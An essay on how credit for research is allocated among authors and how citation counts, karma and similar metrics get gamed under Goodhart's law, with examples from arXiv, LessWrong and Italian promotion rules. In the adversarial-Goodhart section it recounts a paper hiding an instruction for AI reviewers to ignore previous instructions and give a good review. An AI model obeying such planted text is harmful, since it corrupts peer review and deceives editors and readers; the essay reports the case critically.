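Author lists at machine learning conferences have also grown. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, report that the average number of authors per accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Behind the Paper Explosion* that the average team at ICLR grew by 44% between 2017 and 2025. They also found that the average across all computer science preprints on arXiv rose from 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025.

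### What the order of names means

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has usually supervised it. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) tested part of this convention on 397,521 papers written in LaTeX. Researchers often define their own shorthand commands, called macros, and reuse them from paper to paper, so the macros in a file help identify who wrote it. By this measure, first authors wrote the most and later authors wrote progressively less, except that last authors tended to write more than middle authors. A companion study of 411,808 papers, *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), found the same difference between last and middle authors in large teams.

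Macros show who wrote the text but not who ran the experiments. *Patterns of authors contribution in scientific manuscripts* (2016) used authors' own statements about their contributions to study this. It found that first authors were the most likely to have performed experiments and last authors were usually the least likely.

The companion study covered teams of at most eight people, and the convention often doesn't hold for larger ones. Bin Lin comes first only because Lin and colleagues list contributors alphabetically by first name. Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2025) do the same for the 36 core contributors to *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* and warn that the order "does not indicate ranking". Kevin McKee, who led the research, is twentieth. In the Gemini 2.5 report, the initials of the first 43 names spell a hidden message. Sharkey and colleagues seem to have grouped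 most of their names by institution.

Citations can also hide equal contributions. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) found that biomedical papers mostly give the "equal contribution" label to people at the start of the author list, but a citation in the form "Smith et al." names only one of them. *Every Author as First Author* (2023) makes this complaint and playfully proposes printing all the names on top of each other.

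Symbols and headings can also contradict the order of names. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar et al., 2026) marks Andrew Sellergren and Chufan Gao as co-first authors, but Gao comes third in its list of contributions, after a technical lead without that mark. Someone who sees only the names in a database would probably not realize that Gao is a co-first author.

### Four ways to count the same citations

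Suppose a paper has four authors and 1,000 citations. Full counting gives each author all 1,000, while fractional counting gives each of them 250. First-author counting gives everything to the first author. Harmonic counting gives the second author half as much as the first, the third author a third as much, and so on. For a paper with *n* authors, the share of the author in position *i* is

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{1/i}{1+\frac{1}{2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n}}.$$

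| Rule | First author | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Fractional | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Harmonic | 480 | 240 | 160 | 120 | 1,000 |
| First author only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Hagen (2008) argues in *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit* that giving every author full credit inflates the total, and that splitting it equally hides differences between authors. Both rules favor minor contributors over those who did most of the work.

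The harmonic rule gives the least credit to the last author, who may have supervised the whole project. *Harmonic coauthor credit* points out that the formula can be adjusted for a senior author or for equal contributions. One way is to treat the first and last authors as tied for first place and give each the average of the top two shares. Each then gets 360 citations, and the two middle authors get 160 and 120.

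This correction works only if the assessor knows what the order of names means. The harmonic rule would give Bin Lin about 21% of the credit for the audio report and the last of the 71 people listed 0.3%, just because the names are in alphabetical order. McKee would get a twentieth as much as the first person listed, even though he led the work.

The choice of rule can even reverse a conclusion about a whole field. Li and colleagues calculated how many computer science preprints the average active author produced per year:

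| | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
| Fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

Authors put their names on more papers, but the number of authors per paper grew faster. A committee that compares a recent applicant's list of papers with a list from 2012 could easily mistake larger teams for greater productivity.

### Does fractional counting punish collaboration?

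Critics of fractional counting say it gives researchers a reason to refuse help. Suppose three people expect their paper to get 300 citations, or 100 each. If they add a fourth author, the paper needs more than 400 citations before the original three gain anything. In general, adding one person to a team of *n* increases the others' credit only if citations rise by more than 1/*n*, so the penalty is largest for small teams. A theorist working alone would need more than twice as many citations to benefit from adding an engineer who can test the theory, while a team of 28 would need less than 4% more.

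It could also discourage established researchers from working with newcomers. Li and colleagues found that 70.7% of first-time computer science authors with an established co-author published again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers too. Some of the difference is probably because promising newcomers find established co-authors more easily. But if working with experienced people does help, a rule that penalizes mentors would be bad for a field that relies on mentoring.

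Defenders of fractional counting reply that full counting lets researchers raise their totals by adding each other as authors. If four researchers each write a paper alone and each paper gets 250 citations, they can list each other on all four papers and have 1,000 citations each. Under fractional counting, they would still have 250. Fractional counting also doesn't penalise teams that get more done together. Someone in a team of four who helps write four papers in the time it would take to write one alone loses nothing, as long as the papers are equally well cited.

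This is a good reply when collaboration produces more papers or citations, but a weaker one when a co-author improves a paper in ways that citations don't reflect, for example by finding an error before publication. The h-frac, which uses fractional counting, matched scientists' awards better than the h-index did, but the scientists in that study weren't competing for a high h-frac, so it can't show how they would have behaved if they were.

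Fractional counting is more clearly useful for comparing organisations. If a MATS fellow and an Anthropic researcher write a paper together, full counting credits both organisations with every citation. Splitting the citations avoids this double counting. An organisation also has less power than an individual to decide who works with whom.

### Inferring credit from what people cite together

Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, ignore the order of names and divide credit based on which other papers researchers cite alongside the one in question. An author gets more of the credit if researchers often cite the paper together with that author's other work.

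In an invented example, Ortiz and Park write a paper that five later papers cite. Four of the five also cite a paper that Ortiz wrote alone, and two cite a paper that Ortiz wrote with someone else. The method splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors, then multiplies the shares by the number of later papers that cite it along with the joint paper. It multiplies the shares for the joint paper by five.

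| Paper | Weight | Ortiz's share | Park's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Ortiz and Park | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| By Ortiz alone | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By Ortiz and someone else | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Ortiz gets 2.5 + 4 + 1 = 7.5 points and Park gets 2.5, so Ortiz receives 75% of the credit for the joint paper, even though Park may have done nearly all the work. If four of the five later papers had also cited a paper by Park alone, Park's share would have been 46%.

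Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. In 51 of them, it gave the laureates the most credit. One of these laureates was Albert Fert, the third of nine authors, whose share was more than twice anyone else's. The method therefore found laureates whom a rule based on author order would have missed.

But Nobel committees also know who is famous for a subject, so the test is better evidence that the method tracks reputation than that it tracks contribution. Some of the details support this reading:

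- Alex Filippenko was an author of both papers behind the 2011 physics prize. He got the most credit for each, although he hadn't led either.
- Steven Chu shared a prize for work described in a 1985 paper. Just after publication, the method gave almost all the credit to his co-author Arthur Ashkin, who already had well-known papers on the subject.
- Many people think Jocelyn Bell should have shared the 1974 prize for the discovery of pulsars. The method gives her 18.9% of the credit for the paper, less than the 25.0% it gives the laureate Antony Hewish and slightly less than the third author's share.

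Winning the prize also tended to increase a laureate's share afterwards, so cumulative advantage affects this measure too. Shen and Barabási acknowledge that their method measures how the community perceives a contribution, and they warn against using it alone because letters from co-authors could give a completely different picture.

The method would be particularly unfair to someone whose first alignment paper is with a well-known mentor. The mentor would get most of the credit because of their earlier papers, and any follow-up the newcomer published only on a forum would probably be missing from the database.

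### Statements of who did what

A more direct approach is to ask the authors. PLOS, a publisher of scientific journals, has printed contribution statements since 2003, as *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023) recounts. It began with five roles. A workshop led by Harvard and the Wellcome Trust in 2012 started work on a common standard, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which has had 14 roles since 2015:

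- **Planning and management:** conceptualisation, methodology, supervision, project administration, funding acquisition, resources
- **Research:** investigation, software, data curation, formal analysis, validation
- **Presentation:** visualisation, writing the first draft, reviewing and editing.

The three groups are for convenience and aren't part of the standard. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.5% of papers from 2024 in one large database used these roles, though they remain uncommon in some areas of computer science.

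*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes a grid with all 14 roles and a row for each of its 11 authors. A grid like this is easy to search, but a list of roles doesn't show how much each person did. Two people credited with "software" may have written 95% and 5% of the code.

Statements in the authors' own words can be much more informative. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic interpretability paper, names the people who designed, prototyped and built the system that managed its computing jobs, and the person who later added a way to run only some of those jobs. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open language model, lists people by area of work. It puts several names under more than one heading and includes a warning that people often worked across teams.

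Contributions can also change after publication. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), a paper about how language models represent harm to themselves, one author (CB) first gave feedback and found flaws in the early analyses, then designed and ran many new experiments for the second version. Readers could not learn this from author order or any counting rule.

Authors write these statements themselves, and *Beyond authorship* (2025) notes that editors often struggle to check them. A junior researcher may not want to challenge a supervisor's version. Some indirect evidence suggests that the statements are roughly right on average, though it doesn't show that any particular statement is true. First and last authors reported the most kinds of contribution in the 2016 study of such statements, and they also tended to write more than middle authors in the studies of LaTeX files.

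LaTeX files may also become less useful for checking who wrote what. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drafted *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* in Google Docs and had AI convert it to LaTeX, so you couldn't tell from the macros who wrote which part.

No published study appears to have tested whether co-authors of alignment papers agree about their shares of the credit. They probably often disagree, since people see more of their own work than of their colleagues', and even NeurIPS authors who ranked the same joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better. A funder who cares about one paper can ask two of its authors separately what the applicant did and compare the answers.

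### People who aren't on the list

None of the counting rules gives credit to someone who isn't an author. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), another Anthropic paper, thanks one colleague for significant help with framing the paper, three for suggesting important control experiments, and two for supporting the infrastructure behind the main experiments. One of those two, Tom Henighan, is listed as an author on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which credits him with infrastructure work, among other things. He may have done much more for that paper, but whether to list someone as an author or thank them is a matter of judgement.

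Organisations differ on whether computing support earns authorship. Bhagia and colleagues list people who set up and supported the computing infrastructure as authors. Modi and colleagues thank Google's computing team but list only people who contributed directly to the report, which they call "only a small part of the wider effort". An engineer could therefore have a long publication record at one organisation and none at another for similar work.

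Citation counts can give mentors too much credit or too little. Under full counting, a mentor who gives brief advice on ten papers and is the last author of each gets credit for every citation. Another may spend months teaching a new researcher to design experiments and only be thanked in the acknowledgments. It makes more sense to judge mentors by asking the people they have mentored.

Some staff at AI companies have no papers to divide credit for. They may build internal monitoring systems or test models before release, and the company may keep the results confidential. An assessor can ask former colleagues about this work but has little other evidence.

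### When AI does much of the work

AI systems now also do work that would once have made a person an author. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates whole research papers. Its contribution statement credits people with conceiving and coding the system, running it, and reading many of its papers to choose which to submit.

An AI system drafted *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper about the system itself, from its source code and the authors' notes. People guided it through about 500 writing projects, corrected its errors and decided which ideas deserved attention, but no one person wrote the text sentence by sentence. The paper lists only human authors, on the grounds that only people can be accountable for whether its claims are correct and its credit to earlier work is accurate.

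Accountability is a good reason to require human authors, but it doesn't determine how much credit they deserve. Someone can take full responsibility for code they didn't write. Citations to a paper produced this way may still be evidence that its author chooses good questions and notices mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence that the author could have done the technical work.

AI also creates a new problem for fractional counting. A researcher who works with three colleagues gets 250 of a paper's 1,000 citations, while one who uses AI agents instead gets all 1,000. Listing the agents as authors wouldn't help much, because one model can run as a single agent or as hundreds of copies, and there is no obvious way to count them.

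Disclosure is more practical. Kirgis and colleagues list what they used AI for, including copyediting, coding and analysing the logs of the agents they studied. They say they checked its output at every stage and that the core team takes full responsibility for the paper. An application form could include the same disclosure, along with one decision the applicant made and one AI error they caught.

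## What happens when the numbers become targets

Critics of fractional counting worry about how researchers would respond to it, and the same worry applies to any number used to decide who gets a job or a grant. Once people know a number matters, they have a reason to raise it in the easiest way they can find. The usual result, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure people use as a target stops being a good measure.

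In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships in economic data tend to collapse when central banks try to steer the economy with them. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more others will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The familiar short wording of Goodhart's observation comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who applied it to audits of British universities in 1997.

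Campbell's version should worry a research funder most. If alignment researchers start writing for karma, the funder loses a source of information, and the field also misses out on the research those people would otherwise have done.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

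Regressional Goodhart happens even if nobody reacts to the metric. Papers with very high scores usually owe them partly to quality and partly to luck, so someone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest papers. Let *M* be a paper's score on the metric and *Q* its quality, both in standard deviations from the average. If their correlation is 0.4 and they are jointly normal, then

$$Q = 0.4M + \sqrt{1-0.4^2}\;\epsilon,$$

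where $\epsilon$ is everything about quality that the metric misses. It averages zero whatever the score, so a paper 2 standard deviations up on the metric has an expected quality of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The paper beats about 98% of papers on the metric, but a paper of its expected quality would beat only about 79% on quality. There is also a 19% chance that it is worse than the average paper.

The shortfall grows with the score, from 1.2 standard deviations in this example to 1.8 for a paper that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean. The paper with the higher score is still likely to be better, but a funder who pays in proportion to the score will pay far too much for the top papers.

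Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores are so far outside the usual range that the relationship between score and quality breaks down. Among researchers who publish between one and four papers a year, the more productive ones may well be better. Someone who publishes 60 a year is probably splitting up results, sharing authorship freely or generating text, so the trend shouldn't be extended that far. Karma has a similar problem, since LessWrong's highest-scoring post of 2024 was a fundraiser.

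In causal Goodhart, someone raises a metric without changing what made it informative. Good papers attract citations, but so does a prominent listing. Physics papers that landed at the top of arXiv's daily list by accident got more citations for the same work. A fellowship could therefore raise its citation total by teaching its fellows to submit at the right minute, without improving their research.

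In adversarial Goodhart, people exploit a metric because they know others rely on it, as when developers buy GitHub stars. They can now target AI reviewers too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was for any AI model reading the paper to ignore its previous instructions and write a balanced but ultimately good review. The publisher retracted the paper.

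### Citations for promotion and for sale

Italy provides some of the best evidence of citation gaming. A 2010 law required aspiring professors to qualify nationally first. In the sciences, candidates generally had to beat a threshold on two of three measures: papers, citations and the h-index. Self-citations counted toward these thresholds.

*Self-citations as Strategic Response to the Use of Metrics for Career Decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) followed Italian scientists before and after the reform. Self-citations rose strongly among those who stood to gain the most: assistant professors, associate professors and researchers with relatively few citations. This is better evidence of strategic self-citation than a general rise would be, because if scientists had just started writing more papers that built on their own work, full professors should have done the same.

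Self-citation was probably only part of the response. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, measured the share of citations to each country's papers that came from the same country. Italy's share rose unusually fast after the new rules, compared with other large research countries. The researchers think the most likely explanation is a mixture of strategic self-citation and "citation clubs", whose members cite each other. A national total can't show whether such clubs exist, though, and Italian scientists may also have had honest reasons to read more of each other's work.

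Google Scholar is easier to manipulate than the databases that universities pay for, because it collects almost anything that looks like a paper. For *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2014) put six fake documents by an invented author on a university website. Each document cited the same 129 papers by their own research group. Google Scholar counted all 774 citations, which raised the h-indices of real people.

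People can also pay for citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, contacted a citation-selling service under the name of a fictional researcher and bought 50 citations. Someone could also get citations without paying by writing 20 papers that each cite the other 19. This would give them 380 citations and an h-index of 19, even if nobody else read the papers.

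Google Scholar covers more alignment research but has weaker protection against fraud. No published study appears to have looked for bought citations or citation clubs in alignment research, so nobody knows how common they are.

### A dollar for a point of karma

In April 2022, LessWrong tested the effect of incentives on karma by paying for it. An April Fools' Day announcement, *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)*, offered a dollar for each "Good Heart Token", a pun on Goodhart. Users earned tokens when others upvoted their new posts and comments. Self-votes and votes from new accounts didn't count. Users needed at least 25 tokens to cash out and could earn no more than 600.

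Many readers assumed the money was part of the joke. The next day, the organisers confirmed they would pay and extended the offer until 7 April. They also made votes on posts worth four times as many tokens as votes on comments, but soon reduced the ratio to three.

People posted much more. LessWrong's list of posts by date has 10 for 31 March, 35 for 1 April and 28 for 2 April, even though that was a Saturday. Some of the posts on 1 April were the usual April Fools' jokes. Many others were old drafts, and one user had so many that they hit the site's limit of five a day.

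The effect on quality is hard to judge because karma is the obvious measure, and the money had turned karma into the target. The median post ended up with roughly 30 points on both 31 March and 1 April. One later commenter complained that the scheme had produced a lot of bad posts, while another reader was overwhelmed by how many brilliant ones there were.

The clearest evidence of what the payments encouraged comes from *How I got so much GHT*, by a user who was in fourth place at the time. The user had several rules:

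- Write about something familiar, from personal experience, and spend only an hour or two on each post.
- Write posts rather than comments, since posts earn more tokens per vote.
- Avoid controversial subjects.
- Avoid specialist subjects, because people probably don't upvote what they don't understand.

The last rule excluded AI safety. Most of the posts were about software engineering, the user's day job. The user also posted every day, linked to earlier posts, and tried again if a post did badly. They were already fairly well known on the site, and thought this had helped. None of this broke the rules, and readers apparently liked the posts. But if a funder had used the same incentive to encourage alignment research, it would have paid this user for posts on other subjects.

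Paying writers per point also favours short, easy posts over ambitious ones. One commenter argued that a post with 200 karma is more than twice as hard to write as one with 100, and more than twice as valuable, but would earn only twice as much. The satirical *5 Tips for Good Hearting* recommended low-effort posts because few posts earn more than about 300 tokens. *Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God* (Wagner, 2022) warned that people would churn out comments for money or publish more drafts of lower quality.

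Some users also cheated, at least half in jest. On the first day, the organisers noticed two users and a "sock puppet" (a second account run by the same person) trading votes. They confiscated the tokens and fined each account 1,000 more. When one of the users appealed, the organisers reduced the penalty, which left him with −22 tokens and his partner with 114.

The money put some people off. One user didn't want to look greedy, and another felt that a downvote now took money from someone. A third objected that the organisers would check votes for fraud, and stayed away from the site for the rest of the week.

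After the first day, Ben Pace, one of the organisers, thought the effect on regular users had been "pretty good", mainly because people had finally published good drafts. But he expected that payments lasting months or years would make the site's culture worse by changing why people were there and who was voting. He also expected to spend much of his time catching cheats. A week of payments can draw on years of unfinished drafts, but a permanent scheme would run out of them, and authors would then have more reason to write for the tokens.

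### Papers become cheap to write

A language model can write a post much faster than a person who takes an hour or two. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that arXiv's moderators used to rely on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and restricted the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit.

| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
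|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. In the AI category, they grew more than sixfold over those two years (Avasthi, 2026). Gault (2026) reports an increase in thin papers on narrow questions, dense papers written by AI, and "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. A small share of authors submit many of the weak papers and take up much of the volunteer moderators' time.

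On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that October was nonetheless a record month for submissions. If arXiv enforced the cap throughout, at least 21,000 people must have submitted something. There might have been even more papers without the cap, so the record doesn't prove that the cap failed.

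The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors take turns submitting. A team of ten could post 20 papers in a month, while a theorist working alone with three good papers will have to hold one back.

Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the number of volunteer moderators. People can now answer a question in days by using AI for experiments and analysis, and she still considers this human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Her objection is fair. More papers don't necessarily mean worse papers, and an assessor can't tell from a high count whether someone is splitting one study into several papers or using good tools well.

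That same October, OpenAI provided an extreme example of real productivity by publishing 722 manuscripts written by an internal AI model. They reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, although Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspects that people will find more errors. The bigger problem for anyone who counts papers is that the count now mainly shows that someone had access to a strong model. Before AI, 722 papers would have taken a large department years, so the number would have been good evidence of skill and effort. Now two researchers with the same ability could have very different publication lists because one has a larger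 computing budget.

Cheap papers affect citations as well, because every paper has a reference list. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in a year, with an average of 10 citations each. A paper with 20 citations has a field-normalised score of 2. Then people add 100 AI-written papers to the same field and year:

| What the new papers do | Field average | Score of the paper with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
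| They don't exist | 10 | 2.0 |
| Nobody cites them, and they cite nothing in the field | 5 | 4.0 |
| Nobody cites them, and they add 2,000 citations to other papers in the field | 15 | 1.3 |

The paper is the same in every row. Comparing papers from the same field and year normally corrects for growth, but it doesn't help if much of the growth is papers nobody needed.

Some AI-written reference lists include papers that don't exist. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and, according to Retraction Watch, found at least one invented reference in one of every 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The editors of a higher education journal published an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references were wrong or imaginary, and the publisher retracted it.

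Invented references barely change citation counts, since there is usually no real paper to credit. They matter more as a sign that the author didn't check the sources. An author who doesn't notice that a reference is invented may not have read the real papers on the list either, so that author's citations are weak evidence that anyone found those papers useful.

### Counting the citations that AI tools make

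AI systems also cite papers when they answer questions, and the research institute Ai2 has begun to count those citations. In *Making AI citations count with Asta*, Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) released data from Ai2's research tool, Asta. Over about seven months, Asta answered 113,292 queries with nearly five million citations of about two million papers. Ai2 wants researchers to get credit when an AI system relies on their work.

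The ranking partly reflects who uses the tool. Most users are AI researchers, and several of the most cited papers in medicine and materials science are about AI. A paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback ranks fifth overall, but the method has many uses besides safety, so the paper's rank is weak evidence of a contribution to safety.

The most cited 1% of papers received 10.4% of the citations made by the AI tool Asta, compared with 23.2% of the citations in papers that people published in 2025. An earlier version of the analysis exaggerated the difference, and Ai2 corrected it in November 2026. Asta may be better at finding obscure work, or people may cite a few foundational papers out of habit. Other AI tools may still keep citing the same famous papers, because language models asked to fill in missing citations in conference papers have tended to choose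 papers that were already well cited.

Atmakuri and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law would apply if researchers treated the ranking as a target, because they would start writing papers to attract AI citations. An author could also try to raise an existing paper's count by asking Asta a few dozen questions that the paper answers, which might work because the average cited paper has only about 2.4 citations from the tool.

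### Is a small field harder to game?

One reply is that cheating is harder to hide in alignment research, because researchers read each other's work and most specialists know each other. They would soon recognise a fake paper or a strange group of admirers, whereas a biologist can pad a reference list without anyone noticing. A reputation for cheating would also hurt a researcher more than a few citations would help.

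LessWrong's organisers noticed the vote trading on the first day, and users began to downvote lazy attempts to earn tokens. An invented researcher with 380 citations might fool a university administrator but probably wouldn't fool a MATS mentor.

A small field's citation counts are small, so it takes less effort to change them. Suppose five researchers agree that every paper they write will cite one chosen paper by each of the others. If they each write three papers a year, each chosen paper gains 12 citations a year. That raises its normalised score by 0.24 in a field where the average paper has 50 citations, and by 1.2 in a field where the average is 10, which is more than an average paper's whole score of 1.

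If five people who work on the same narrow problem agreed to trade citations, the agreement would also be hard to prove. They ought to cite each other anyway, and the other experts who could judge whether the citations are necessary may be their friends, rivals or future employers. The fact that researchers in the field know each other therefore protects it better against manipulation by strangers than against favours between colleagues.

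Familiarity also doesn't prevent milder kinds of gaming. The user in fourth place on LessWrong did nothing that readers could object to. A researcher can choose a popular topic, write an accessible introduction instead of a replication, or split one result into three posts, and colleagues may not mind or even notice. These choices probably distort alignment research more than fraud does, though nobody seems to have measured either.

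The field may also be outgrowing the protection that comes from specialists knowing each other and each other's work. MATS had 2,200 applicants for one cohort, and arXiv's AI category grew sixfold in two years, so nobody can know everyone or read everything. People outside the field also use the metrics, and a donor who sees only a citation total doesn't benefit from what specialists tell each other in private.

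### Defences

Using several measures helps most with regressional Goodhart, because a paper is less likely to be lucky on all of them. Suppose two metrics each have a correlation of 0.4 with quality. The benefit of averaging them depends on how strongly they correlate with each other:

| Correlation between the two metrics | Correlation of their average with quality | Expected quality of a paper 2 standard deviations up |
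|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (their errors are unrelated) | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The middle row uses the correlation Chu and colleagues found between the stars and citations of safety benchmarks. So adding a second metric helps, but only modestly if it mostly repeats the first.

Combining several metrics helps less against deliberate gaming if one action can raise more than one of them. A popular thread on social media can bring a paper citations, karma and stars at once. Some measures also aren't worth adding. A LessWrong administrator considers page views a terrible proxy, and recalled that the most viewed post of the year had apparently never passed the Annual Review.

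Excluding self-citations is easy and works fairly well against the crudest methods. A researcher with 20 papers that cite only each other would drop from 380 citations to none. But each member of the citation club would keep all 12 of the citations they receive from it each year. The rule also penalises honest people, especially in alignment theory, where someone who spends five years developing an idea that few others work on has good reasons to cite their own earlier papers.

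A better option is to show citation totals with and without self-citations, and ask about any large difference. An assessor could also count the different people who have cited a paper, rather than the papers that cite it. Each chosen paper in the club would then have four citing researchers, however many papers they wrote. For an organisation such as MATS, the equivalent is to separate citations by its own fellows and mentors from all the others.

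Audits work well against outright fabrication. Software can check whether the references in a paper exist, and a person can see whether dozens of citations come from a handful of unrelated papers. But the penalty has to be credible. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written papers, but Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts that its staff can police so many submissions. Auditing votes can also reduce privacy, since moderators may have to look at who voted for what.

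Gatekeeping can also exclude good work. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science position papers and review articles unless they had already passed peer review. Alignment researchers write many such papers to propose research agendas or question basic assumptions. If more of these papers now appear only on forums, citation databases will miss even more of the field's conceptual work.

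None of these checks stops a researcher from splitting one study into five legitimate papers. A funder can remove the incentive by limiting how many works each applicant may submit. If the limit is three and someone reads all three, additional papers don't help the applicant, and it makes more sense to spend the time improving the best ones. Applicants would still choose work they expect the reader to like, so the funder could also read one paper picked at random from their full publication list.
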